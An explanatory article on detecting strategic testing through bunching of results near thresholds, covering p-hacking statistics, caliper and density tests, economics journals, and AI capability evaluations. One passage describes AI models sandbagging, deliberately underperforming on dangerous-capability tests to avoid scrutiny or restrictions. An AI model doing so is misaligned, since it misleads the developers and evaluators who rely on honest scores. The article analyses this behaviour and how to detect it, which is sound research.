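# Bunching of reported results near decision thresholds as evidence of strategic testing

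## Thresholds, test results and the incentive to land on the right side

Many decisions depend on whether a test result falls above or below a fixed value, called the threshold. A journal is more likely to print a statistically significant finding, a factory may keep running if its emissions stay under a limit, and a pupil gets a diploma for reaching the pass mark. The people who run or report the test usually prefer one side of the threshold, the passing side. When enough of them act on that preference, more results fall just on the passing side than the rest of the results would suggest. Economists call this surplus bunching, or excess mass. They first studied it in tax data, according to Kleven's (2016) review of the method, *Bunching*, and researchers have since looked for it in journals, drug trials, exams and pollution records.

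The incentive to adjust a result is strongest when it falls just short of a threshold. Suppose a trial measures how far a drug lowers blood pressure, and a small choice in the analysis, such as leaving out one patient with odd readings, raises the estimate by 0.2 millimetres of mercury. That hardly changes the conclusion if the drug seemed to do almost nothing or to work very well. But if the estimate was just short of statistical significance, the extra 0.2 may decide whether the trial counts as a success. Kleven's review distinguishes kinks, where the rate of reward changes, from notches, such as significance thresholds and pass marks, where the reward itself rises or falls all at once.

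### Standard errors, z-statistics and p-values

The estimate in the blood pressure trial is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo. A second trial with other patients would give a somewhat different figure by chance alone. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. In this example, it is 2 millimetres. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the z-statistic, so an estimate of 4 millimetres has a z-statistic of 2.

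The p-value expresses the same comparison as a probability. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, give the American Statistical Association's informal definition: the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a summary of the data at least as extreme as the one observed. The model normally includes a null hypothesis, here that the drug does nothing. If that is true and the trial is reasonably large, chance pushes the z-statistic beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other about 5 per cent of the time. An absolute z-statistic above 1.96 therefore corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same extra 0.2 millimetres then has these effects:

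| Estimate, before and after | z-statistic | p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 → 1.2 | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.62 → 0.55 | no → no |
| 3.8 → 4.0 | 1.9 → 2.0 | 0.057 → 0.046 | no → yes |
| 8.0 → 8.2 | 4.0 → 4.1 | 0.00006 → 0.00004 | yes → yes |

The evidence barely changes in the middle row. The Association's statement describes a p-value near 0.05, taken alone, as only weak evidence against the null hypothesis, and the p-value is not the probability that the drug is useless. The statement also advises against basing scientific or policy decisions solely on which side of a threshold a p-value falls. People still use the 0.05 threshold partly out of habit. Wasserstein and Lazar recall the statistician George Cobb's observation that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and that people use it because they were taught it in college.

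The temptation is therefore mostly limited to results near the threshold. *Star Wars* (2013), a summary by the labour economics institute IZA of a study of economics journals, compares results to traffic lights. Green results are safely significant, red ones are hopeless, and amber ones lie in between. Researchers would mainly try to turn amber results green.

### Bunching, jumps and the counterfactual distribution

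Evidence of strategic testing comes from the pattern of many results. A single result just past a threshold does not prove it, because some results would fall there anyway. The pattern is easiest to see in a histogram, which sorts results into bins of equal width and shows the number in each bin as a bar. With more results and narrower bins, the tops of the bars come closer to a smooth curve called the density, which is higher where results are more concentrated.

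If nobody responded to the threshold, the density would normally be smooth across it. There is no natural reason for z-statistics of 1.97 to be much more common than z-statistics of 1.95. Researchers call this no-response distribution the counterfactual distribution, and they have to estimate it because they can't observe it.

Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, demonstrates the standard method on American charities, which may file a simpler tax form if their income stays below a threshold. Marx sorts 264,770 observations into bins $1,000 wide, excludes those between $80,000 and $130,000, where the threshold could have distorted the count, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve is then extended across the gap to estimate the counterfactual distribution, meaning how many charities would fall in each bin if there were no threshold. The excess mass is the number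 of charities just below the threshold in excess of that estimate, and there is a matching shortage above the threshold.

The surplus need not match the gap exactly. Marx also finds that some charities near the threshold drop out of the data, most likely because they file late or not at all, and this seems to matter at least as much as the bunching. The researcher also has to extrapolate the curve across the gap, so the size of the estimated surplus depends partly on the shape chosen for the curve.

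A jump is a sudden change in the density exactly at the threshold, with or without a pile-up beside it. Suppose two neighbouring bins, one on each side, would each hold 40 results if nobody responded to the threshold. If 15 results move from the failing side to the passing side, the bins hold 25 and 55, which is both a jump and bunching. If half the results on the failing side go unpublished instead, the bins hold 20 and 40, which is a jump without bunching because the passing side still holds the 40 results it would have held anyway.

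McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, turned the search for a jump into a formal test, known as a density discontinuity test. He introduces it with a doctor who assigns heart patients at random to two waiting rooms and plans to give the drug only to those in room A. If the patients find out, room A gets crowded. To measure the crowding, McCrary draws a histogram with very narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold, and then smooths it separately on each side. This gives two estimates of the density at the threshold: f₊, approached from above, and f₋, approached from below. The size of the jump is

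θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

which is zero when the two estimates meet. For bins of 25 and 55, the crude version is ln(55/25), or about 0.79.

McCrary tried the test on two sets of votes with a threshold at one half. In popular elections to the US House of Representatives, where no one can control the exact total of thousands of ballots, he found no jump in the density of the Democratic vote share at the threshold. He found strong evidence of a jump in roll-call votes inside the House, where members vote in public, deal with each other repeatedly and can trade commitments until a bill has the votes it needs. Such trading involves no false count, so the jump shows only that somebody could closely control the result and wanted it on one side. The test also relies on people moving results in the same direction. If teachers raised some pupils' marks over a pass mark and lowered equally many others below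 it, the two changes would cancel out and the density would look smooth.

### Four ways to reach the passing side

Someone who wants a passing result can improve, or at least change, the thing being measured. A factory subject to an emission limit can fit a filter. McCrary mentions an American law against job discrimination that covers only firms with 15 or more employees. An employer who would otherwise hire 16 people might stop at 14 to avoid being covered. Lawmakers may dislike that response, but it isn't strategic testing, because the firm really does have the 14 employees it reports.

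Choosing among analyses can change the reported result without changing the drug or factory being tested. A researcher can drop unusual cases, swap one outcome for another, or add and remove control variables until the p-value falls below 0.05. This is usually called p-hacking. Wasserstein and Lazar write that reporting only the analyses that pass makes the p-values "essentially uninterpretable". The problem arises whenever researchers choose what to present based on the results and don't tell the reader how they chose, even if they act in good faith and run few formal tests.

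A tester can also keep the analysis fixed and repeat the test. When a drug does nothing, one trial has a 5 per cent chance of reaching p below 0.05 by luck, and the chance that at least one of five independent trials does so is 23 per cent. The average of five trials is a better guide than any one of them, but repetition becomes a problem when the decision to repeat, or the choice of which run to report, depends on the earlier results.

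The last possibility is to falsify the number, either by recording a different figure or by rigging the measurement. An examiner can add two marks to a paper that fell two short. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data and testing of its diesel cars. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI safety tests, cites this case.

Falsifying results always counts as strategic testing. Choosing among analyses or repeating a test counts only if the tester does it to get a passing result and then reports that result as if it came from a single planned test. All of these practices can produce a surplus of results just past the threshold, but so can honest improvement. For example, many factories might report emissions slightly below a limit because they fitted filters just good enough to comply, or because they invented their readings. Distinguishing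 between these explanations requires further evidence, such as independent measurements at the same chimneys.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models

Companies that build the most advanced AI models now face thresholds of their own. Before releasing a model, they run dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems, and whether it could carry out AI research without human help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common forms. The least demanding compares a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. Another tests for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as the laboratory know-how that novices lack. The most demanding simulates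 part of an attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it.

The developer's own staff run many of these tests. Government AI institutes and outside firms run others, but they depend on the developer for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

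A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) surveys the policies of about a dozen developers, which prescribe responses ranging from extra security to halting development. Such measures cost money and delay a product, so developers usually want results below the threshold, as a factory does under an emission limit. But a company wants a high score on a general test of ability that it quotes in its advertising. Developers also sometimes reach conclusions that go against their commercial interest. In 2025, several announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

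Some legal thresholds do not involve a test score. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A developer could stay under that figure by training with less computation, which would change the measured quantity itself.

Capability thresholds are mostly descriptions in words, such as the ability to give novices meaningful help with a weapon. To apply one, a developer needs a rule-out threshold, a test score below which it concludes that the model lacks the ability. McCaslin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. A model that scores below 60 almost certainly lacks expert skill, but one that scores 60 or above might have it, so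 the developer has to test further.

Chance matters here much as it did in the drug trial. Suppose the test has 48 questions, each marked right or wrong. A model with 28 right answers scores 58 per cent and one with 29 scores 60, so one question can decide which side of 60 a model falls on. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, and a model that would get 65 per cent right in the long run would still score below 60 about one time in five. The Frontier Model Forum points out that even a large measurement error hardly matters when a model is far from a threshold, but a small difference in score may be important near one.

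### Weak tests and underperforming models

The score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails when given only the question may succeed with internet access and ten tries. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

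Weak elicitation is the easiest way for a developer to seek a low score, because it doesn't require falsifying any numbers. It is a form of choosing among analyses. The developer can stop improving the prompts while the score is still comfortably low, or report results only for the version of the model trained to refuse dangerous questions. Refusals lower the score, but the knowledge is still in the model, and users may be able to get around the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing versions with reduced safety restrictions.

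How much elicitation is enough is still a matter of judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's promise to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools so as to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". It gave the developer 50 per cent on this item because the policy offered no evidence that the effort would match what real attackers might do. However, a low score on a capability test does not necessarily mean that anyone aimed for one. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, even when the testers are careful.

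A model can also cause a low score itself by sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on an evaluation, possibly to avoid scrutiny or restrictions. This can mislead a developer who tests in good faith. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes earlier work in which models did badly on evaluations of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance, and in which either the model or its handlers could influence the score. If a developer trains or instructs a model to fail, the strategy is the developer's, and the case belongs with falsified numbers. A model that holds back without being trained or told to is a separate problem, which researchers look for by trying to recover the hidden ability or by studying patterns in the model's answers. Bunching can be evidence about the conduct of developers,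 who choose the tests and the elicitation and decide which scores to publish, all while knowing where the threshold is.

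## How different ways of retesting change the reported distribution

Every check for strategic testing compares reported results with those that honest testing would have produced. Nobody can observe the honest results, but they have one property that needs only weak assumptions. Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, writes an honest result as

T = H + Z

where H is the true value and Z is the noise, or chance error. True values differ from one drug or AI model to the next, in a pattern nobody knows. The noise follows a bell curve and doesn't depend on the true value. Repeated tests of one drug therefore give a bell curve centred on its true value, and the density of everybody's results is an average of such curves:

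f(t) = average of φ(t − H) over all true values H

Here φ is the bell curve of the noise. A bell curve has no jumps, so an average of bell curves has none either. The density of honestly reported results is therefore smooth at the threshold whatever the true values are, and a jump there needs another explanation.

Aiming products at the threshold can by itself create a hump in the histogram near the threshold, but not a jump at it. Suppose that passing a test of a dangerous ability means scoring below 0.60, that the standard error is 0.03, and that every developer has trained its model down to a true score of exactly 0.58. The scores scatter around 0.58, and about a quarter land above 0.60.

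Such a hump can look like cheating in a caliper test, which compares the number of results in equally narrow bands on either side of a threshold. Of 1,000 honest scores from these models, about 248 would fall in the 0.02 just below the threshold and 161 in the 0.02 just above. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) leaves caliper tests out of its comparison for this reason. Narrower bands reduce the problem but contain fewer results, so analysts often try several widths. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) used widths from 0.05 to 0.50 on z-statistics and found little consistent evidence of bunching. The density discontinuity test allows for the distribution's slope near the threshold.

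The premise requires the results to contain smooth noise. A firm's count of its employees has almost no noise, so employers who stop at 14 employees can produce a jump. Test scores also move in steps, about 2 percentage points on a 48-question test, so bins narrower than a step will be full or empty because of the step size alone. Faridani notes that rounding similarly creates small bumps in the distribution of published z-statistics, which can cause false alarms.

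### Fresh runs after a failure

A model with a true score of 0.62 should fail under the same threshold and standard error. But its true score is only two-thirds of a standard error above the threshold, so it passes a single run with probability 0.25. If the developer runs a new, independent test after each failure, the chance of a pass rises to 0.58 with up to three runs and 0.77 with up to five.

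Suppose the developer reports the first passing score or, if every run fails, the last score. Let q be the chance that a single run fails (here 0.7475), k the maximum number of runs, and f the density of a single run's score at the threshold.

A reported score just below 0.60 can come from any of the runs. The first run contributes f. The second contributes qf, because it takes place only if the first one failed, the third contributes q²f, and so on up to run k. A reported score just above 0.60 can come only from the last run, after k − 1 failures, which gives qᵏ⁻¹f. Dividing the first total by the second removes f:

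density ratio at the threshold = (1 + q + … + qᵏ⁻¹) / qᵏ⁻¹

With two runs this is 1.75/0.75, or about 2.3. With three it is about 4.1. For 1,000 developers with identical models, the formula gives these numbers:

| Runs allowed | Developers who pass | Scores from 0.595 to 0.600 | Scores from 0.600 to 0.605 | Density ratio at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | 50 | 56 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 441 | 88 | 42 | 2.3 |
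| 3 | 582 | 116 | 31 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 767 | 152 | 17 | 9.7 |

The two bands differ slightly even in the first row because the honest density is still rising towards 0.62.

The ratio can also be written as 1 + 1/q + … + 1/qᵏ⁻¹. Each of these k terms is at least 1, so the ratio is at least k whatever the true score. Faridani shows that retesting only after a failure always leaves a jump, which a statistical test can find with enough results, though it may need many. If only one developer in five retests, and only once, the ratio in this example drops from 2.3 to 1.2.

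Retesting makes passes more common but does not move them closer to the threshold, because each pass is still a single run that scored below 0.60. About 81 per cent of passes lie within one standard error of the threshold, whether everybody runs the test once or up to five times. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014), in *P-curve*, make the same point about researchers who discard a failed study and start again with new data, which doesn't change the expected distribution of their significant p-values. An analyst who looks only at the passes, to check whether too many are narrow, will therefore not detect the retesting.

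That result is exact only when all the models have the same true score. In a mixed group, retesting helps the worst candidates most, and their rare passes tend to be narrow. Suppose half the models have a true score of 0.55 and half 0.65. Allowing three runs instead of one raises the share of passes within one standard error of the threshold from 25 to 30 per cent, a small shift compared with the jump. Elliott and colleagues calculated the distribution of p-values for fresh datasets at three effect sizes and found no hump in any of them, only the break at the threshold.

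The size of the jump depends a good deal on which failure the developer reports. Reporting the first failure instead of the last makes no difference, because the runs are independent. If the developer reports the better of two failures, more of the reported failures fall close to the threshold, and the ratio drops to (1 + q)/(2q), or about 1.17. If the developer always makes every run and reports the lowest score, pass or fail, there is no jump. In simulations from *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023), reporting the first significant p-value produced a clear break at the threshold, while always reporting the smallest p-value produced a smooth decline.

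Developers may also retest only after near misses. Suppose they retest once, with a fresh run, only after scoring between 0.60 and 0.63, and then report the second score whatever it is. Their chance of passing rises to only 0.35, compared with 0.44 if they retest after any failure. But the selective retesting is easier to detect, because it thins out the scores just below the threshold, making the density ratio there 3.6 instead of 2.3.

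*Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) models how long a researcher would keep repeating tests and derives significance thresholds that allow for this repetition.

### Adding data to one running average

A developer can instead keep the failed run, add more questions to it, and stop as soon as the overall score drops below 0.60. This sounds more respectable, since no data go to waste, but it leaves a very different pattern. Freuli, Noventa and Lombardi (2026), in *New frontiers in the p-hacking practices*, write the average after each new batch as

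new average = (n_old/n_new) × old average + (m/n_new) × average of the batch

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of observations before and after, and m is the size of the batch. When the batch is small, the average barely moves. A standard error of 0.03 corresponds to a test of about 260 questions. If a model has 157 of them right, its score is 0.604. Ten more questions with only four right answers bring it to 161 out of 270, or 0.596, which is a pass by a hair.

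When the developer adds one question at a time, a score that was at least 0.60 after 260 questions cannot fall below 0.5977 after 261. Every pass the developer gets by adding questions therefore lies within 0.0023 of the threshold, and later passes lie even closer.

If the running score is modeled as a random walk and developers can add questions for as long as they like, about half of them eventually pass. Of 1,000 developers, some 250 pass at the first look and roughly 240 later. This produces bunching in the full sense. The band from 0.595 to 0.600 would hold around 290 results, compared with about 50 when everyone runs the test once and 116 with up to three fresh runs.

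The other half never pass, because a running average settles towards the true score of 0.62. Fresh runs are a much more effective way to cheat, because ten of them would give the same model a 95 per cent chance of passing.

Statistical significance differs because the standard error shrinks as data accumulate. An ever smaller average is then enough to bring the z-statistic past 1.96, and a researcher who keeps adding data indefinitely is sure to get there even if the drug does nothing. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* (Reinagel, 2023) simulated 10,000 experiments with no true effect, each starting with 8 observations per group and adding 4 more after every nonsignificant result, up to 1,000. The additions raised the number of false positives from 495 to 4,262.

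Published simulations of this practice also show the pile-up. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated 400,000 experiments that started with 20 observations per group and added five to each group after every non-significant result, up to 40 per group. If a drug has no effect and researchers don't retest, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. With the added data, more of them fell towards 0.05. But when the effect was real and the original study had a 79 per cent chance of detecting it, the significant p-values were still heavily concentrated near zero.

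Hartgerink, van Aert and colleagues (2016), in *Distributions of p-values smaller than .05 in psychology*, found the same limit with 20 million simulated p-values for each of three effect sizes. Their simulated researchers started with 24 people per group and added eight more per group up to three times. A bump appeared just below 0.05 when the true effect was zero or small, but not when it was half a standard deviation. Every simulated researcher was willing to add data in all three cases, but with the larger effect, so many p-values fell well below 0.05 that those just under it no longer formed a bump. A missing bump is therefore poor evidence that nobody adds data after a nonsignificant result.

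Fresh runs and accumulated data produce different distributions because they differ in how strongly each result correlates with the next. With fresh data the correlation is zero, and a passing result can land anywhere on the passing side of the threshold. Simonsohn and colleagues show that as the correlation approaches one, a p-value that has just crossed 0.05 must lie very close to it. The same is true of small changes in the analysis, such as dropping one outlier or swapping one control variable for another, because they reuse nearly all the data. Elliott and colleagues worked out a case in which two regressions had a correlation of 0.99, and the density of p-values had a second peak at 0.05.

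When a developer reruns an AI model on the same questions, the results are only partly independent. The model may answer differently each time, but an unusually hard set of questions stays hard. The developer is therefore less likely to get a lucky score than the formula for independent runs implies, and passing scores after a rerun will tend to be closer to the threshold.

Retesting can visibly distort the distribution of reported p-values while only slightly increasing false positives. Reinagel also simulated researchers who added data only when the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, and who stopped at 32 observations per group. This left a visible trough just above 0.05, but the false positive rate rose only from 5 to 6.25 per cent.

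### Withheld failures

When developers withhold failures, fewer results are reported on the failing side of the threshold. The density therefore jumps at the threshold, but results don't bunch on the passing side. If developers withhold a share w of their failures, the density just on the passing side is 1/(1 − w) times the density just on the failing side.

Withholding failures can produce exactly the same distribution as retesting. If the 1,000 developers whose models have a true score of 0.62 each run the test once, and together they withhold 57 per cent of the failures, the proportion of reports at each score is the same as if everybody had retested once after failing. Only the number of reports differs, at about 572 instead of 1,000, so an analyst would have to know how many models the developers tested to distinguish the two. With a mixture of true scores the match is no longer perfect,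 but Elliott and colleagues warn that in general nobody can separate p-hacking from publication bias without further assumptions.

Withholding is easier to distinguish from a pile-up, because a pile-up changes the shape of the distribution among passing results. Lakens (2015), in *On the challenges of drawing conclusions from p-values just below 0.05*, used this difference to question De Winter and Dodou's claim that questionable research practices were spreading. They had based the claim on their finding that p-values from 0.041 to 0.049 became more common in scientific abstracts between 1990 and 2013, and did so faster than those from 0.051 to 0.059.

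Lakens compared neighbouring bands of p-values on the same side of the 0.05 threshold over three successive periods. Below the threshold, the ratio of p-values in the 0.03s to those in the 0.04s hardly changed (1.13, 1.09 and 1.11). Above it, the ratio of p-values in the 0.05s to those in the 0.06s fell from 2.27 to 1.94 and then 1.79. Lakens suggests that journals had become less willing to accept results that narrowly missed the threshold, though he calls this speculative.

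### Invented numbers

Someone who makes up a result doesn't need a lucky run and has little reason to claim more than a bare pass. If one in ten of the developers who failed on a single run writes down 0.599, about 75 results will share that value. The band containing it would otherwise hold about 50 results in total, and noise could not produce such a narrow spike.

Psychology journals show a mild form of this bunching. Hartgerink and colleagues collected 258,050 test results from eight journals or groups of journals. Among the exactly reported p-values, 2,682 fell in a narrow band ending at 0.05 and 2,218 in an equally narrow band ending at 0.04. Without manipulation, p-values should become rarer towards 0.05. The bunching disappeared when the team recalculated the p-values from the test statistics printed beside them, leaving 1,404 results in each of two neighbouring bands just below 0.05.

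Rounding explains part of the bump. Of the 2,470 p-values that researchers had reported as exactly 0.05, 67 per cent were larger when recalculated. Ordinary rounding to two decimals accounts for some of these, but only 50 to 54 per cent of the values reported as 0.02, 0.03 or 0.04 were larger. Recalculation can catch this because the researchers printed the correct test statistic next to the wrong p-value. It would miss anyone who altered both, and a careful forger could also spread out the invented numbers to avoid a spike. Detecting that requires a backcheck, an independent repeat of the measurement.

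The table sets out the pattern each practice tends to leave and the checks that could reveal it.

| What the tester does | Shape of the reported results | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one test and reports it | Smooth through the threshold, perhaps with a hump if many true values lie nearby | None needed, though a caliper test with wide bands may give a false alarm |
| Makes fresh runs after a failure, then reports the first pass or the last failure | Jump at the threshold, with passes no closer to it than usual | Density discontinuity test; a log of all runs |
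| Makes a fresh run only after a near miss | Larger jump, with a trough just on the failing side | Density discontinuity or caliper test; a log of all runs |
| Adds data to one running average and stops on crossing | Pile-up against the threshold, which many comfortable passes can hide | Caliper test or estimate of excess mass; a sample size fixed in advance |
| Withholds failures | Thinner failing side and an unchanged passing side | Density discontinuity test for the jump; a register of all tests to tell it from fresh runs |
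| Invents a passing number | Narrow spike just on the passing side | Caliper test; recalculation from the raw data; backcheck |
| Always makes several runs and reports the best | Smooth shift towards the passing side, with no jump | A log of all runs |

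## Economics journals: too many results just past significance

In 2006 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Neil Malhotra circulated a draft about the *American Political Science Review*, a leading journal in their field. Healy (2006), in *Attractive Models*, reproduced the draft's main histogram of results from the journal's regressions. A regression estimates how much one quantity changes with another, such as voter turnout with campaign spending, and each estimate has its own standard error and z-statistic. The histogram had a tall bar just past the significance threshold and a small one just short of it.

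Healy blamed both journals that reject negative results and authors who search for significant ones. His readers disagreed about which mattered more. One argued that researchers must have reworked borderline models until they passed. Another replied that the tall bar just past the threshold was hardly taller than the next one out, so the histogram looked more as if failed results were missing than as if passing ones had been added. A third asked why it mattered, since if everyone cheats by the same amount, the 5 per cent threshold just becomes a 6 per cent one. The reply was that nobody knows whether everyone cheats equally or whether some conclusions attract more cheating.

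### The caliper test

*Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?* (Gerber and Malhotra, 2008) turned the comparison of the two bars into a formal test. The analyst converts every published result into a z-statistic and chooses a band width, usually a percentage of 1.96. A 10 per cent band runs from 1.764 to 1.96 on the failing side and from 1.96 to 2.156 on the passing side. The analyst then counts the results in each band and ignores the rest.

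If the density is nearly flat over such a short stretch, an honest result inside the bands is about equally likely to land on either side, like a tossed coin. The chance that at least k out of n results land on the passing side is then

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k results out of n. If 15 of 20 results are on the passing side, P is about 2 per cent. If 75 of 100 are, the proportion is the same but P drops to about 1 in 3.5 million. For the *Review* and the *American Journal of Political Science*, Gerber and Malhotra rejected the hypothesis of no bias at a level of 1 in 32 billion.

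The coin-toss calculation treats every result as independent, but results from the same article often are not, because researchers may test the same hypothesis several times on the same data. Twenty such results carry less information than twenty from different articles, so the calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Later studies therefore usually adjust their standard errors for results that come from the same article.

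Even a very small P doesn't identify the cause of the excess. Gerber and Malhotra use "publication bias" for anything in publication practice that biases the published estimates. BITSS's *Do statistical reporting standards affect what is published?*, a teaching summary of their article, lists four possible causes. Editors may reject insignificant results, or authors may not submit them. The other two are forms of p-hacking, in which researchers may enlarge a sample after a near miss or search through models and subgroups until they find a significant result.

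### How wide should the bands be?

Wider bands contain more results, but the density is less likely to be flat across them. Its slope depends on the studies' power, meaning their chance of finding a significant result. Replicability Index's *Publication Bias* notes that the two bands contain equal numbers of results only when power is about 50 per cent. With less power, more honest results fall just short of significance than just past it, and with more power the reverse is true.

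The table shows what share of honest results within the bands would fall on the passing side, first if no study is testing a real effect and then if every study has 80 per cent power.

| Band width | z-statistics compared | Passing share, no real effects | Passing share, 80 per cent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.862 to 2.058 | 45% | 52% |
| 10% | 1.764 to 2.156 | 41% | 54% |
| 15% | 1.666 to 2.254 | 36% | 56% |
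| 20% | 1.568 to 2.352 | 32% | 58% |

A share of 58 per cent in the widest bands could therefore come from honest, well-designed studies. In a field full of studies of effects that do not exist, 50 per cent would already be suspicious. More data do not solve this problem, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the slope and mistake it for manipulation. Replicability Index describes a simulation of fewer than 200 high-powered studies with no bias, in which the caliper test indicated bias every time.

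*Examining publication bias* (Schneck, 2017) compared bands of different widths around the significance threshold, using simulated literatures of 100 and 1,000 studies. The 5 per cent band kept false alarms at or below the intended rate, while the 15 per cent band produced too many in the larger literature. But the narrow band often missed real bias. In a typical case where researchers repeated failed studies with new data, it detected the bias about 13 per cent of the time with 100 studies and about 64 per cent with 1,000.

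Schneck's test was roughly 19 percentage points better at detecting simulated researchers who added control variables to the same data than those who collected new data. Those who collected new data tried up to ten datasets and, if none gave a significant result, published the result closest to significance. This put extra results just short of the threshold and made the imbalance around it smaller, which probably explains part of the difference.

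Schneck recommends the 5 per cent band for large collections of studies on different questions. According to *Are most published research findings false?*, which applied the test to psychology, this band compares p-values from about 0.039 to 0.05 with those from 0.05 to about 0.063. That study also mentions that wider bands have the advantage of absorbing some of the inaccuracy from rounding.

### Two humps in three leading journals

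The caliper test uses only results close to the threshold. *Star Wars* (Brodeur, Lé and colleagues, 2016), the study behind IZA's comparison with traffic lights, covers the whole distribution. It uses 50,078 tests from 641 articles published between 2005 and 2011 in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review* and the *Journal of Political Economy*.

They read the articles to find the tests of the main hypotheses, and left out control variables and checks that the authors expected to be insignificant. The average article contained 78 tests, and a few contained far more, so they also weighted the tests to give each article equal influence. About 27,000 of the tests were significant at the 5 per cent level.

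The distribution of z-statistics had two humps. The first was close to zero, and the second was between 2 and 4. Values between 1.2 and 1.65 (p-values between about 0.25 and 0.10) were scarce, with the low point around 1.5. This valley was well below the significance threshold, so the missing results were not only those that fell just short of it.

A journal's preference for significant results could explain why they outnumber results that narrowly miss significance. The shortage of near misses compared with clearly insignificant results is harder to explain this way, because an editor who likes low p-values should prefer 0.15 to 0.60. Researchers' choices could explain it, since a researcher can make a near miss significant more easily than a clearly insignificant result, and gains more from doing so than from turning a clearly insignificant result into a near miss.

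Brodeur, Lé and colleagues used this difference to separate selection, in which somebody publishes or withholds a finished result, from what they call inflation, in which mostly researchers choose analyses with better z-statistics. They began with a counterfactual distribution of z-statistics before any selection or inflation. They took one set of candidates for this distribution from standard mathematical curves that fall steadily from zero. They produced another by running millions of regressions between variables drawn at random from four economic datasets, as the later paper *Methods Matter* describes.

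They then divided the density of published results by the counterfactual density at each z-statistic:

r(z) = published density at z / counterfactual density at z

If selection is the only influence, r(z) is proportional to the chance that a result gets published. The team assumed that this chance never falls as the z-statistic rises. They fitted the best non-decreasing curve to r(z), attributed the part it captured to selection, and treated the rest as inflation.

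Suppose that 50 of every 100 red results in the counterfactual distribution appear in print, compared with 40 of every 100 amber results and 75 of every 100 green ones. Selection can explain why green results appear more often than amber ones. But if amber results are at least as publishable as red ones, at least 50 of every 100 should have appeared, so at least 10 are missing. Researchers may have turned these into green results before anyone else saw them.

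The team used this method to estimate that 10 to 20 per cent of the tests with p-values between 0.05 and 0.0001 were misplaced. The surplus in that range roughly matched the shortage at p-values above 0.10. They regard the estimate as a minimum because the method attributes to selection everything that selection could explain, so it does not count any inflation by researchers that resembles selection.

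### Could selection explain both humps?

The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the study on his blog in 2014. He agreed that selection did not fully explain the pattern but doubted that inflation explained the rest. He argued that in many projects the researcher keeps changing direction in response to the data, so there was never an original analysis whose result could be nudged over the threshold. Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. It makes the figure of 10 to 20 per cent harder to interpret, because that figure depends on there being a fixed set of honest results, some of which researchers then inflated.

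In the comments, Lakens objected that a dip just below 1.96 might not come from p-hacking. He had produced one in a simulation with no p-hacking by mixing studies that had real effects with studies that did not, and applying publication bias to only one group. He added that he might be missing something.

The four original researchers later conceded a similar point. *Corrigendum* (Roodman, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with the economist David Roodman, withdrew the claim that steadily increasing selection cannot produce two humps. Its counterexample starts with studies that have no real effects, so that z-statistics follow a bell curve around zero. Journals publish every significant result and one in ten of the others. The published density peaks at zero, falls towards 1.96, and then jumps tenfold, to about 1.5 times its height at zero. This gives two humps without any p-hacking.

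With the right counterfactual distribution, the method would not have given a wrong result in this example, because r(z) is low up to 1.96, high afterwards, and never falls. But nobody knows the right counterfactual distribution for economics. If the frequency of z-statistics from honest testing falls more steeply between 0 and 1.65 than the team assumed, the valley may just reflect that decline, leaving little or no inflation to explain.

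According to the correction, the original comparison of candidate curves was also unfair, because the team had stretched the Cauchy distributions to fit the published results but had not stretched the rival Student distributions. Roodman and colleagues kept the original estimates and still think selection is unlikely to explain both humps.

The best evidence for their view comes from differences between articles. The two humps were much less pronounced in articles that did not mark significant results with stars or bold type. They were also weaker in articles with a theoretical model, in those based on experiments, and in the work of older and tenured economists. Selection by journals would not obviously produce this pattern, whereas p-hacking should be more common where researchers have more to gain or more room to choose. But the comparison is observational, and the original study notes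 that authors may leave out stars when significance is not in doubt or when they have no significant results to mark.

### Differences between research methods

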